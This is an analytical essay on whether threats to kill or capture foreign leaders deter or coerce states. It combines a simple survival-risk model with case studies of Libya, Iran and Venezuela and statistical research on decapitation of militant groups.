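A simple model can show how much personal danger would deter a leader. Suppose a leader is thinking about invading a neighbor. He expects a benefit b from the invasion and places a value V on his own survival. Another state will kill him with probability p1 if he invades and p0 if he doesn't. Assume that he gets the benefit whether or not he survives, perhaps because he cares about his place in history.

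Staying at home is then worth (1 − p0)V to him, and invading is worth b + (1 − p1)V. He invades if the second amount is larger, which simplifies to:

b > (p1 − p0)V

His decision depends on how much danger invading adds, not on the total danger. Suppose the invasion is worth a tenth as much to him as his life, so b = 0.1V. If p1 is 0.30 and p0 is 0.05, invading adds 0.25V of danger for a gain of 0.1V, so he stays at home. If p1 is still 0.30 but p0 is 0.25, staying at home hardly protects him. Invading then adds only 0.05V of danger for the same gain, so he invades.

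A leader may also face danger at home, because backing down under threat can make him look weak to his generals, and a ruler who loses power violently often loses his life as well. *What Vox Couldn't Publish*, a 2026 essay on leadership strikes, argues that leaders who seem unable to respond "risk internal fracture". If backing down carries a 0.2 chance of overthrow, and overthrow is as bad for him as death, the danger of staying at home rises from the original p0 of 0.05 to 0.25. Invading then adds only 0.05V of danger, so he invades even though the same foreign threat deterred him before.

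In this example, deterrence fails if backing down carries a risk of overthrow above 0.15. The risk is not always that high. If the generals think the invasion is foolish, the leader may be in more danger of overthrow for ordering it than for canceling it, and the foreign threat gives him an excuse to cancel.

Leaders also differ in how much they value survival. Some would give up almost anything to stay alive, while others, perhaps including Khamenei, care more about their religion, their regime or their reputation after death. If a leader valued the invasion at 0.4V instead of 0.1V, a p1 of 0.30 could not deter him even if staying at home were perfectly safe.

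The same reasoning applies to a successor whose predecessor has just been killed. CSIS's *Why Decapitation Will Not Solve the United States’ Iran Problem* allows that Iran's new leaders might decide they must be more pliable to survive, but it doubts on historical grounds that much improvement will follow. A killing can raise the successor's estimate of p1. But if he believes the attacker would have killed his predecessor however the predecessor behaved, it also raises his estimate of p0, and he has no more reason to comply than before.

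### Red lines, blame and control

In the model, the leader knows which action will put him in danger. Real threats are often vaguer. Zegart recalls American officials warning in 2014 that violating Ukraine's sovereignty would be "unacceptable" and that Russia would "pay a price". A threat against a leader's life would have to be much clearer about what he must avoid.

The American proposal of November 2026 had a similar problem. Its supporters wanted to remove so-called hardliners from Iran's government. A leader can stop enriching uranium or firing missiles, and outsiders can often check whether he has. It is much less clear how he would stop being a hardliner, or prove to someone choosing targets in Washington that he had. Killing people for their opinions might still produce a more moderate government if moderates replaced them, but it would do so by removing hardliners, not by deterring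 them.

The other state also has to blame the right person. Everyone can see who has sent tanks across a border, but a cyberattack or a bombing by an unknown militia may leave doubt. The leader in the first case faces a 0.30 chance of death if he is blamed and a 0.05 chance otherwise. Suppose the other state blames him half the time when he is guilty and a fifth of the time when he is innocent. His chance of death is then 0.175 if he orders the attack and 0.10 if he does not. The difference of 0.075 is too small to outweigh a gain of 0.1V.

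Mistakes about who is responsible for aggression weaken the threat of a strike, because leaders might escape punishment when they are guilty or be struck even when they show restraint. AI could help if it made investigations more accurate. If it mostly made them faster, leaders might have more reason to fear strikes for things they had not done.

Finally, the leader must control the behavior that the attacker wants to prevent. Threatening a president does little good if the decision belongs to a general, or if an allied militia would attack whatever the president said. Killing leaders can make this worse, because the threat can end a war only if someone still has enough control to end it. At a rally in October 2026, Trump complained that so many Iranian leaders were dead that "we don't know who the hell we're dealing with anymore" (quoted in DeCamp 2026, *Trump Officials Discuss Killing More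 Iranian Leaders*).

### Why obedience may not look safe

In the model, an assurance works only if it convinces the leader that p0 is low. Strong countries may find this especially hard. Sechser argues that powerful states are surprisingly bad at coercion partly because they cannot credibly promise to restrain themselves. The target resists partly to protect its reputation, because it expects more demands if it looks easy to push around.

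In the months around Khamenei's death, Iranian officials had good reason to doubt that a deal would protect their leaders. On February 21, 2026, a week before he died, Axios' *Trump's Iran options* reported that the administration would consider a deal allowing Iran "token" nuclear enrichment. It also reported that officials had presented Trump with options for attacking the supreme leader directly. A negotiator might see these as a reward for agreeing and a punishment for refusing, but Khamenei could not know whether a deal would remove the threat of attack or only postpone it.

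The Americans could not offer complete safety on their own either. During negotiations in April, American officials worried that Israel wanted to kill Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, and its parliamentary speaker, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, according to a New York Times report that DeCamp cites. For those men, p0 was the chance that anyone would kill them if Iran cooperated. An American promise would have lowered p0 only to the extent that it also restrained Israel.

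### How cheaper strikes raise both risks

Better technology should make a strike more likely to work, whatever the reason for ordering it. The chance that a leader dies is the chance that someone orders a strike multiplied by the chance that it succeeds. The table again uses invented numbers and shows an attacker that first improves its technology and then becomes less restrained. The leader still values the invasion at 0.1V.

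| | Older technology | Better technology, same restraint | Better technology, less restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a strike order if he invades | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Chance of a strike order if he stays at home | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Chance that a strike succeeds | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Danger if he invades (p1) | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Danger if he stays at home (p0) | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
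| Extra danger from invading | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| His decision | Invades | Stays at home | Invades |

The second column shows the outcome that supporters of the restraint argument hope for. The attacker's behavior is unchanged, but its strikes now work half the time instead of a tenth of the time. That raises p0 from 0.01 to 0.05 but raises p1 by much more, so the leader decides against aggression. Better technology can therefore deter a leader who was previously undeterred, even though it makes him slightly less safe when he behaves well.

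In the third column, the attacker has started striking leaders who have not invaded anyone. The extra danger from invading falls back to 0.05, the same as with the older technology, so the attacker gains no deterrence even though the leader is worse off than before.

There are good reasons to expect some movement toward the third column. Zegart argues that governments are more likely to start and sustain drone operations because they cost so little, and that voters are more likely to support them. She presents this as an advantage because it makes threats believable. But a government that becomes more willing to kill a leader for an invasion probably also becomes more willing to kill one for building a weapon, sheltering a militia or obstructing a negotiation. Some of those killings might be justified on other grounds, but other leaders would still learn from each one that avoiding invasions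 is not enough to keep them alive.

A government could try to keep p0 low by reserving leadership strikes for a few acts that it names in advance, and by passing up opportunities to kill leaders who have not committed them. However, a leader usually would not know that the government had passed up a chance to kill him. Telling him would prove that it had chosen to spare him, but it might also reveal which of his phones or guards it had used to find him.

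Public rules would be easier for a threatened leader to see. Laird's exemption for diplomatic talks is meant to preserve the good faith that makes diplomacy possible. The same reasoning supports protecting leaders while they comply with an agreement, since they will not sign one that leaves them as exposed as before. A joint promise with allies would cover more potential attackers. A law requiring a legislature to approve each strike would make casual killing harder, but it would also slow a strike after real aggression and could warn the target to hide.

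A government can publicly cancel the bounties Dourado proposes, which leaves private hunters with no financial reason to continue. This is an advantage over air strikes, because a leader can see that a bounty is gone but not whether an air force has deleted his file. However, the government could restore the bounty the next day, and by then an industry of hunters would have learned where he sleeps.

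Fear of retaliation may keep p0 low more effectively than any promise. The tacit agreement among politicians, which Dourado dislikes, gives every government a reason not to kill foreign leaders over small matters, because its own leaders could be next. But if governments are also afraid to retaliate against an invader, p1 stays low too, which weakens the restraint argument. The threat would work best if politicians were frightened enough to leave peaceful leaders alone but still willing to kill aggressive ones.

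## Whether threats to leaders have changed state behavior

The United States has threatened many foreign rulers, so researchers can check the theory against what those rulers did next. Hosmer's 24 cases run from Yamamoto in 1943 to Milosevic in 1999. Most were American operations, but some were by other countries, such as Russia's killing of the Chechen president Dzhokhar Dudayev in 1996, and some were plans that nobody carried out, such as a British scheme to assassinate Adolf Hitler.

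### Four ways to threaten a ruler

Earlier writers had mostly studied one kind of operation at a time, but Hosmer compared direct attacks on leaders with coups, rebellions and invasions.

| Method | American successes in removing a leader | Effect on hostile governments' behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attack | Yamamoto (1943) | Little |
| Coup | Mossadeq in Iran (1953), Diem in South Vietnam (1963) | Little |
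| Rebellion | Arbenz in Guatemala (1954) | Some bargaining leverage in Angola, Afghanistan and Nicaragua |
| Invasion | The rulers of Grenada (1983), Panama (1989) and Haiti (1994) | The strongest and most lasting |

Fidel Castro, Qaddafi, Noriega, Saddam, bin Laden and the Somali commander Mohamed Farah Aideed all kept up the policies that Washington opposed after it had tried to kill or overthrow them, even after what looked like narrow escapes. They held out despite their fear. When the Soviet envoy Yevgeny Primakov visited Baghdad in February 1991, Saddam was gaunt and seemed to have lost 30 or 40 pounds in four months, but he still refused to leave Kuwait unconditionally. After the coalition's ground troops had beaten his army, he immediately accepted every demand at the ceasefire talks, apparently because he thought those troops might march on Baghdad.

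Hosmer gives several reasons why leaders defied the threats. Most had survived plots before and trusted their own security. Some thought they would lose the support of the people who kept them in power if they gave in. Noriega, for example, negotiated a deal to leave office but told an American official that his junior officers had threatened a coup when they heard about it. A few leaders were willing to die for their cause. Better tracking might destroy a leader's trust in his security, but it would not remove the risk of a coup or frighten a leader who is willing to die.

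Rulers seem to have responded more to bombing when they feared their own people. Hosmer writes that Emperor Hirohito accepted the Allied terms in 1945 partly because he expected further hardship to set off a revolution that would destroy the throne. Similar worries helped end the war over Kosovo in 1999. In Nicaragua, the American-backed rebels could not hold a single town, but the government agreed to elections to get rid of them, and then lost. The United States was officially seeking something short of overthrowing the government, so the government had something to gain by making concessions.

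These cases are a weak test of what a reliable threat would do. Nearly all the direct attacks failed, so they mainly show how leaders behave after surviving one. Saddam had good reason in 1991 to think the Americans could not find him, and a ruler who has watched Israel's campaign in Iran might think differently. The selection of cases also hides successful deterrence, because a leader who dropped a plan for fear of an American attack would probably never have become one of the 24 cases. Hosmer's evidence is strongest for leaders who were already in a serious conflict with the United States, and for them it is quite discouraging.

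### Libya after the 1986 raid

Supporters of leadership strikes have often cited the American air raid on Libya in April 1986 as a success. It followed the bombing of a Berlin disco, and its targets included the compound where Qaddafi lived. President Reagan said he hoped to give Qaddafi reasons to change his behavior and warned, "If necessary, we shall do it again." Laser-guided bombs exploded within 50 feet of the residence. They reportedly killed Qaddafi's 15-month-old adopted daughter and seriously injured two of his sons. Qaddafi was apparently in an underground bunker, and the American aircraft carried no weapons that could reach one.

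The raid seems to have frightened Gaddafi. He left the compound, traveled around the country in an armored bus and avoided sleeping in the same place two nights in a row. The State Department linked Libya to 19 terrorist incidents in 1986 and to six in each of the next two years.

That decline is less impressive than it looks. The total for 1986 probably includes reprisals for the raid itself, since attacks on Americans abroad rose sharply right after it, with 18 in April alone by one count, and Hosmer believes Libya was directly responsible for several. European governments had also expelled Libyan diplomats and watched the rest more closely, which made it harder for Libya to organize attacks whether or not Qaddafi wanted to. He also took more care to hide his involvement, so investigators may have missed some incidents.

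A count of incidents also leaves out how deadly they were. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people, including 189 Americans. A Scottish court convicted a Libyan intelligence officer in 2001. The bombing killed far more Americans than all of Libya's other attacks combined, and Hosmer considers it most likely a delayed revenge for the raid. Another bomb killed 171 people on a French airliner in September 1989, apparently because France had opposed Libya in Chad. The raid may have helped reduce the number of attacks, but it is hard to say that it succeeded in keeping Americans alive.

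Reagan's warning also turned out to be wrong. When investigators traced the Lockerbie bomb to Libya, the United States went to the United Nations instead of bombing Qaddafi again. The UN banned international flights to Libya and restricted its purchases of oil equipment. Libya eventually handed over two suspects to have those sanctions suspended. This was the clearest concession in the dispute, and it came from economic pressure, more than a decade after the United States bombed Qaddafi's house.

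### Iran after Soleimani

The Pentagon said it killed Soleimani on January 3, 2020, to deter future Iranian attacks. Trump then threatened to hit 52 sites in Iran if it retaliated against Americans. Five days after the killing, Iran fired more than a dozen ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops, after warning the Iraqi government. Nobody at the bases died, though the Pentagon later diagnosed brain injuries in more than 100 service members, and neither government escalated further.

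Hanania points to this restraint, and he is right that many experts had expected worse. But Iran had avoided open war with the United States for decades before 2020, because it would have lost. The missiles also let its leaders claim revenge. On the same night, an Iranian air defense crew on alert for an American counterattack shot down a Ukrainian airliner and killed all 176 people aboard, which caused a domestic crisis and made the government even less willing to fight.

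Over a longer period, the behavior that the United States wanted to stop does not appear to have changed much. In March 2020 rockets killed two Americans and a British soldier at a base near Baghdad. In August 2022 the US Justice Department charged a member of Iran's Revolutionary Guards with trying to arrange the murder of John Bolton, Trump's former national security adviser, probably to avenge Soleimani. In January 2024 a drone from an Iranian-backed militia killed three American soldiers in Jordan. Meanwhile, Iran raised its uranium enrichment from less than 5 percent to 60 percent, close to weapons grade.

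Not all of this can be blamed on the strike. Iran had already begun breaking the limits of the 2015 nuclear agreement in 2019, after the United States withdrew from it, and the attack in Jordan came during the war in Gaza. The case also tests the restraint argument only indirectly, because Khamenei decided Iran's regional policy and nobody had attacked him.

### Venezuela after Maduro

Venezuela offers the best evidence that removing a leader can coerce the government he leaves behind. After American forces captured Maduro on January 3, 2026, and took him to New York to face drug charges, his vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over. Trump told The Atlantic the next day that she would face severe consequences, probably worse than Maduro's, if she did not do what was right. American forces had just shown that they could enter her capital and seize the country's leader.

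Her government has cooperated ever since, on a growing range of issues. By early September it was talking with Washington about elections, energy deals and an end to sanctions (Rodríguez Ángel, *Delcy Rodríguez y Estados Unidos abordan agenda electoral junto a acuerdos energéticos*, 2026). Later that month she met Trump in New York, and they agreed on American participation in Venezuela's oil industry (Pulzo, *Trump y Delcy Rodríguez se reúnen en Nueva York*, 2026). On November 18 she received Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, in Caracas and announced that the two countries would resume the military cooperation that Hugo Chávez, Maduro's predecessor, had broken off in 2005 (la diaria, *Pete Heghseth y Delcy Rodríguez anunciaron la reanudación de la cooperación militar*, 2026).

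Washington made further demands as earlier ones were met. Sheldon (2026) observes in *VENEZUELA* that the United States already had very favorable economic arrangements and was now seeking help with its security priorities in the region. Fear of further demands is supposed to make governments resist the first one, but Rodríguez accepted the later ones too.

It is hard to tell how much of this comes from fear. In September Rodríguez attributed the progress to "pragmatic dialogue" that benefited both countries (Guárate, 2026, *Venezuela y EEUU afianzan agenda de cooperación en áreas estratégicas*). In an interview with The New York Times on December 5, she called the January operation a transformative event (Kurmanaev and Pager, 2026, *Líder da Venezuela aposta em economia e diplomacia discreta*). A leader would have good reason to talk this way whether she was acting out of fear or simply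 liked the deal.

Other pressures also pushed her toward cooperation. Venezuela depends on oil exports, and the United States had warships off the coast and had begun blocking sanctioned oil tankers in December 2025. Part of what the United States obtained after capturing Maduro had also been available before. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that his government had offered to open Venezuela's oil and gold projects to American companies, and that Washington had turned the offer down. The military agreement is a bigger change and harder to imagine under Maduro.

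Several conditions that made the cooperation possible would be difficult to reproduce elsewhere.

The Americans removed one man and left in place a government that could carry out a bargain. Rodríguez already held the second-highest office, and the ministries and army kept working under her. If the operation had killed her and the senior generals, Washington might have found nobody able to deliver the oil.

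Her government could also meet the demands and stay in power. Opening oil fields and cooperating with the Pentagon embarrass a movement that built its identity on opposing the United States, but neither removes it from office. The agreements may even strengthen the government. De La Cruz (2026), in *Venezuela and the U.S. sign agreement to resume technical-military cooperation*, a Venezuelan state radio account, presents strengthening the country's armed forces as one purpose of the November deal. A free election is the demand that could remove Rodríguez from office, and Kurmanaev and Pager portray her in December as relying on the economy and quiet diplomacy to keep power.

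Cooperation also brought rewards, above all the prospect of sanctions relief. And Venezuela could not hurt the United States badly in return. It had no missiles that could close a shipping lane or hit American bases across a region, and its allies did not come to its aid. A government with such missiles might have used them, or at least bargained harder.

Venezuela is therefore a good example of compellence but weaker evidence that the capture deterred anyone else. In the eight weeks between the capture and the attack on Khamenei, Iran's leaders did not accept Washington's terms.

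### Leaders who expect to be punished

Individual cases are too open to interpretation, so some political scientists have looked for patterns across many leaders. Hein Goemans of the University of Rochester began with what happens to leaders after they lose power. *Which Way Out?* (Goemans 2008) separates regular exits, such as losing an election or reaching a term limit, from irregular ones, which mostly involve a coup. About 8 percent of leaders who left in a regular way suffered exile, jail or death, compared with 80 percent of those removed irregularly.

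A ruler may therefore care as much about how he loses office as when. Chiozza and Goemans found in *Peace Through Insecurity* that leaders at higher overall risk of losing office were less likely to start an international crisis. But that measure combines presidents who expect to lose an election with dictators who expect their generals to shoot them. When Goemans separated the two kinds of risk, he found that international conflict barely affected a leader's risk of a regular exit but significantly affected his risk of an irregular one. He concludes that starting a conflict to stay in power makes sense only for leaders who fear removal by force.

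His most vivid example is Idi Amin of Uganda, who used a war with Tanzania to deal with his own army. By 1978 Amin had purged his second in command, and some of his best regiments had revolted. He sent soldiers across the border into Tanzania after the rebels, and Tanzanian troops later found the bodies of 120 Ugandan soldiers where there had been no fighting. Tanzanian commanders concluded that Amin's men had executed mutineers and left the bodies there to look like battle deaths.

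These results do not apply directly to leadership strikes. The 8 and 80 percent figures measure what happens to leaders after they lose power, not how many more wars frightened leaders start. The danger to leaders in Goemans's data also comes mainly from within their own countries. A dictator can send disloyal officers to the front, but he cannot get rid of a foreign air force that way, and attacking the country that is trying to kill him will usually put him in more danger.

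Goemans's earlier work on leaders who are already losing a war is more relevant. He asked why the German and Russian governments kept fighting the First World War after realizing they were losing, and found that the reason was what their leaders expected to happen to them after defeat. A leader who expects to die after even a modest defeat is personally no worse off if the defeat is total, so he may prefer a risky offensive to a bad peace. This is known as gambling for survival or gambling for resurrection.

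A losing ruler's interests can differ from his country's, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose he can either sign a peace that gives up one province or order a last offensive with a 25 percent chance of losing no territory and a 75 percent chance of losing three provinces. The offensive would lose 2.25 provinces on average, so the country should take the peace. But suppose also that a coup would follow the peace, that he has only a 10 percent chance of surviving it, and that he will live if the offensive succeeds and die if it fails. He then orders the offensive because it raises his chance of survival from 10 to 25 percent.

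A leader who cares only about survival will gamble whenever the chance of winning is greater than his chance of surviving a settlement, even if he is neither reckless nor deluded. Goemans and Fey (2008) make a related point with a formal model in *Risky but Rational*. In their model, a leader accepts gambles because he needs the support of certain people at home, and their support depends on how the conflict turns out. Goemans and Alexandre Debs extended the idea to peace bargaining in a 2010 article. They argue that a leader can safely concede more when the consequences of losing office are milder and his hold on office depends less on the outcome of the dispute. They offer this as one reason democracies seldom fight one another, since a defeated prime minister can normally return to private life.

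A threat to kill whoever starts a war can therefore deter a leader from starting one, but it can also make him less willing to end a war he has already started. He cannot undo the invasion, and if the threat still stands, it lowers his chance of surviving a settlement. In the example, a believable offer of safety that raised that chance from 10 percent to 30 percent would be enough to make him accept the peace. A government that wanted both to deter wars and to get leaders to end them would have to threaten those who start wars and then spare them if they stop, which would weaken its next threat.

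### The comparison with the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court, which opened in The Hague in 2002, offers another way to study personal punishment. It can prosecute individuals, including heads of state, for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. If leaders change their behavior because they might be imprisoned, that at least partly supports the idea that personal danger restrains them.

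Jo and Simmons (2016), in *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?*, conclude that the court can deter some governments, as well as rebel groups that want to look legitimate. They compared killings of civilians in about 100 countries that had experienced civil war (Harvard University, *Researchers say International Criminal Court is flawed but essential*). Intentional killings fell most in countries that were under the court's jurisdiction and had growing human rights organizations (Jo and Simmons, *Running numbers on ICC deterrence*, OpenGlobalRights). Jurisdiction alone did little to restrain rebels, except for some secessionist groups with a central command, but rebels seemed to show more restraint once the court opened an investigation.

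The size of the effect is disputed. An early version of the study put the average reduction in intentional killings by governments that joined the court at 60 percent. openDemocracy's *To prevent atrocities, count on politics first* argues that the methods are shaky and any real effect is far smaller. Governments choose whether to join, and those that never meant to kill civilians have less to fear from joining. Atrocities continued in Libya and Sudan, which came under the court's jurisdiction without joining it. OpenGlobalRights' version of the essay complains that these failures are not counted against the claim that joining prevents atrocities. Jo and Simmons acknowledged in ORG's *Deterring Atrocities* that other scholars had pointed out gaps in the analysis, and the journal has published a correction to their article. Given these problems, it is best not to rely on the 60 percent figure.

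The political scientist Daniel Krcmaric has studied a drawback of the same policy. Unpopular rulers used to have what he calls a "golden parachute", a comfortable exile abroad. Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines retired to Hawaii, Jean-Claude Duvalier of Haiti went to the French Riviera, and Amin settled in a villa in Saudi Arabia after losing his war with Tanzania (Krcmaric 2018, *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice*). Leaders who had presided over atrocities once went into exile at almost the same rate as other leaders, but now they are about six times less likely to flee abroad (Krcmaric 2018, *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*).

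Leaders who cannot flee safely may fight on instead. In *The Price of Justice*, Krcmaric compares the years before and after Britain's 1998 arrest of Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former dictator. It was the first time a foreign state had arrested a former leader for international crimes, and other rulers could hardly have planned for it. Krcmaric argues that the loss of safe exile led guilty leaders to cling to power and gamble in conflicts they would once have escaped. Other changes in that period could also have affected the comparison, but the result is what Goemans's work would predict. In *The Justice Dilemma*, Krcmaric argues that international justice deters some atrocities but also prolongs some wars.

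Missile strikes differ from court prosecutions in ways that matter for both effects. The court publishes the crimes it prosecutes and has to prove them, while a government planning a strike is a party to the dispute and can change its reasons at any time. Jo and Simmons also attribute part of the court's influence to local activists and to a government's wish to look respectable. An air strike may well turn those activists against the country that launched it. But the court has no police force and can take years to bring a suspect to trial, so a ruler might reasonably fear a drone much more.

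The two threats also have different effects on a ruler's willingness to step down. The court can seldom reach a president who controls his own police, so he is safer in office than out of it. A leadership strike is most dangerous to him while he rules, because the attacker wants to stop what he does with his power. Resigning could therefore save his life, but only if the attacker leaves former leaders alone and he can find a country willing to take him.

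## What losing leaders does to militant and criminal groups

Most statistical claims that leadership strikes work or backfire come from studies of terrorist groups, rebellions and drug cartels, because governments have killed or captured hundreds of their leaders. These cases are of little use for judging deterrence, since nearly all the groups were already fighting when governments went after their leaders. They are better evidence of what an organization does after it loses its leader.

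### Why simple comparisons mislead

Comparing groups that lost a leader with groups that did not can mislead, because governments hunt hardest for the leaders who worry them most. *The Effectiveness of Leadership Decapitation in Combating Insurgencies*, a Belfer Center policy brief, gives the example of the night raids that the United States stepped up in Iraq and Afghanistan when militants posed an especially strong threat. If violence stays high after such raids, they look useless, even if the violence would have been worse without them.

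A government can just as easily make the opposite mistake and credit a leader's arrest for a defeat that was already coming. A rebellion that is falling apart has more informers and fewer safe villages, so its leader is easier to catch in the months before it collapses.

Differences in how long groups last also distort the comparison, because longer-lived groups have more time to lose a leader. Suppose every group has a 10 percent chance of losing its leader each year, and the loss has no effect. Only 10 percent of groups that last one year will have lost a leader, compared with 96 percent of groups that last 30 years. A researcher who overlooked this might wrongly conclude that losing a leader helps groups survive.

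### How long groups last without their leaders

In a 2009 article, the political scientist Jenna Jordan examined 298 incidents of leadership targeting between 1945 and 2004. According to the University of Chicago Magazine's *Rethinking the rolling heads*, she concluded that the strategy was ineffective and often prolonged a group's life. Her test was whether the group survived more than two years after the attack.

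In *Targeting Top Terrorists* (2012), Bryan Price, an American army officer, thought this test was too strict and compared it to rejecting chemotherapy because of its short-term side effects. He collected data on 207 terrorist groups active between 1970 and 2008, leaving out groups too minor to matter, such as the Autonomous Decorators, whose only attack was to throw bags of paint at Germany's interior ministry.

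In Price's data, 131 groups lost a top leader to death or capture, and about 70 percent of them had ended by 2008, compared with 58 percent of the 76 other groups. Because that comparison ignores timing, Price used a survival model to estimate a group's risk of ending in a given year, provided it had lasted until then. Losing a leader multiplied that risk by between 3.6 and 6.7, depending on how long he assumed the effect lasted.

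These multipliers usually apply to a low yearly risk, so their effect is smaller than it sounds. If a group has a 3 percent chance of ending in a given year, a multiplier of 3.6 raises that to about 11 percent, and the group will probably still exist at the end of the year. Only 40 of the 131 groups ended within two years of losing their leader. Price and Jordan therefore disagree less about the short term than their conclusions suggest.

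The effect was largest for young groups. In one version of Price's model, the multiplier is

e^(2.17 − 0.073t)

where t is zero in the group's first year and rises by one each year. The multiplier is about 8.8 in the first year and 4.2 after ten years. After 20 years the formula still gives about 2, but Price thinks the real effect may have disappeared by then. His advice to governments is to remove leaders early or spend the money on something else.

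To test whether losing a leader causes groups to end, Price looked at leaders who died of illness or in accidents. Their groups were 2.5 times as likely to end as groups that had not lost a leader this way. That supports his case, since accidents do not usually happen because a group is losing. But there were few such deaths, none of the groups ended in the year its leader died, and the result falls just short of statistical significance.

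Price also found that groups were more likely to end after a leader resigned or colleagues threw him out, and he could not show that killing or capturing leaders had a larger effect. He concludes that governments could weaken a group by encouraging its internal quarrels. But groups already in decline may change leaders more often, which could explain part of the pattern.

Jordan later expanded her data to 1,276 cases of leadership targeting between 1970 and 2016. According to Miller's (2023) review of her book *Leadership Decapitation*, she attributes a group's resilience to a bureaucracy with rules that outlast any one person, support from the surrounding community, and an ideology that does not depend on the leader. Peru's Shining Path declined after the police captured its founder, Abimael Guzmán, in 1992, but Jordan attributes the decline mostly to the group's weak organization and loss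 of local support.

Price found that religious groups normally last longer than nationalist groups but are almost five times as likely to end after losing a leader, perhaps because followers rely on him to interpret the cause. Jordan found that Islamist groups were nearly three times as likely as others to renew their attacks within a year. Both findings could be true, since a group can attack more often for a year and still break up sooner than it otherwise would have.

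### Hits and misses against insurgents

Patrick Johnston, a political scientist at RAND, tried to account for differences between groups by comparing successful attempts to kill leaders with attempts that narrowly failed. Two economists had already used this method to estimate the effect of killing national leaders. It works if luck decides which attempts succeed, and luck often seems to. In 1916 American agents poisoned the coffee of the Mexican rebel Pancho Villa, who drank at least half of it and was only slightly ill. Russian agents once hid explosives in a car that was due to carry Dudayev, the Chechen president, but his plans changed and he rode with another driver.

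Johnston, in *Does Decapitation Work?* (2012), found 118 attempts to kill or capture insurgent leaders between 1975 and 2003, of which 46 succeeded. A war was 27 percentage points more likely to end, and the government 32 points more likely to win, in a year when the government killed or captured the leader than in a year when it tried and failed. The uncertainty ranges are wide, roughly 12 to 43 points for the war ending and 18 to 46 for a government victory, but neither includes zero.

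These are large effects. A government in Johnston's data had about a 5 percent chance of winning in an average year, and adding 32 percentage points would raise that to 37 percent. The Belfer Center's brief describes the result as making victory "almost 33 percent more likely", which would raise 5 percent to only a little under 7 percent.

The difference between successful and failed attempts could arise because failed bombings anger civilians and help the rebels. So Johnston compared both with similar years in which the government made no attempt. Failed attempts lowered the government's chance of victory by only about two percentage points, which could easily be random variation, so most of the difference seems to come from the successes.

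His evidence on the number of insurgent attacks is much weaker. In the simplest version of the analysis, groups that lost a leader carried out about 24 percent more attacks than groups whose leader escaped. After Johnston adjusted for the region, the type of operation and the previous year's attacks, the estimate changed to about 81 percent fewer. An estimate that changes this much deserves little weight. In an earlier draft, *Assessing the Effectiveness of Leadership Decapitation in Counterinsurgency Campaigns* (2010), Johnston wrote that he would need better data to make a persuasive case about attacks.

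The method also depends on successful and failed attempts happening in similar wars. Johnston compared the countries' wealth, population, army, political system and terrain, and found only a modest difference in population. But none of these measures shows who was winning at the time. Raids succeeded 64 percent of the time and bombings 29 percent, and a raid is easier when government troops control the area. Johnston got nearly the same results after adjusting for the type of attempt. Still, villagers who think the rebels have lost may turn in their leader, which makes both a successful attempt and a government victory more likely.

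### Drone strikes in Pakistan

The American drone campaign in Pakistan let researchers study repeated strikes with similar weapons in one region. In *The wane of command*, Rigterink (2021) used the hit-or-miss method to study what militant groups did in the months after a strike. She read accounts of about 379 strikes between 2004 and 2015, of which 137 targeted an individual leader, according to Political Science Now's *Drone Strikes Targeting Terrorist Leaders Could Increase Terrorism*.

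For each group, Rigterink compared the change in attacks after a strike hit a leader with the change after a strike missed. Groups carried out more attacks worldwide after a hit. The increase was statistically significant in three of the next six months, at 47.7 to 70.3 percent. She found no sign that groups were merely carrying out planned attacks sooner or replacing deadly attacks with less lethal ones.

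Rigterink's design has an advantage over earlier studies that compared hits with misses because it follows separate groups over time. This let her adjust for lasting differences between groups and for the period. The period matters because drone operators' accuracy and violence in the region both changed over the years, so a study that ignored the date could mistake one trend for the effect of the other.

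However, comparing hits with misses can overstate how much killing a leader increases attacks, because a miss may itself reduce them. Suppose a group normally carries out 10 attacks a month. A leader who narrowly survives a missile may go into hiding and cut the number to 8, while his death would raise it to 12. The hit would then produce 50 percent more attacks than the miss but only 20 percent more than no strike.

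By contrast, Johnston and Sarbahi's study of the same campaign, *The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan*, linked strikes between 2007 and 2011 to fewer and less deadly attacks. The study compares weeks with and without strikes, and Rigterink notes that it could detect only short-term effects inside Pakistan's tribal areas. A group might stop fighting near the drones and attack a city hundreds of miles away, or stay quiet for a week and then return. Rigterink's own study would include those attacks because she counted a group's attacks everywhere over six months.

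*Were Drone Strikes Effective?* (2022) used captured al-Qaeda documents to show that the drone campaign did appreciable damage to the group's organization, though less than the campaign's more enthusiastic supporters might expect. The damage appeared late in the campaign, which suggests that persistent pressure mattered more than any single death. A study of the months after one strike could easily miss such delayed damage.

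### What happens when fighters lose their supervisor

Rigterink thinks the best explanation for her results is that leaders lose control of their fighters. A leader controls fighters by giving orders and punishing those who disobey, but both require contact, which can reveal where he is. Militants in Pakistan responded to the drones by avoiding phones and skipping meetings, and some leaders were out of touch with their men for months. A new leader has the same problem and usually has less authority.

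How fighters use this freedom depends on what they want. Senior leaders have often learned that killing civilians costs them public support, while younger fighters may want revenge, loot or a promotion. Al-Qaeda's leaders repeatedly told their branch in Iraq to kill fewer Muslim civilians, but the branch ignored them. After an American drone killed Hakimullah Mehsud, the head of the Pakistani Taliban, the group reportedly argued about whether civilians were legitimate targets, and its attacks rose sharply.

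Abrahms and Mierau (2017), in *Leadership Matters*, tested this idea in two regions: Afghanistan and Pakistan, and Israel and the Palestinian territories. In both, successful strikes on leaders led militants to shift their attacks from military to civilian targets. Their data treated all the groups in Afghanistan and Pakistan as one, so differences between groups or a trend over time could have affected the result. Rigterink's better data showed a similar pattern. Attacks on civilians and unclaimed attacks were among those that increased most after a successful strike, and fighting within groups also increased.

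Leaders' loss of control is probably only part of the explanation. Rigterink also found more attacks on soldiers and more attacks that groups publicly claimed, which a group might choose to prove that it is still strong. But a case study by Abrahms and Potter in *Explaining Terrorism* (2015) supports the view that control matters. They argue that pressure on the leaders of the al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigade, a Palestinian group, let low-ranking members carry out attacks on civilians that they had already wanted to make.

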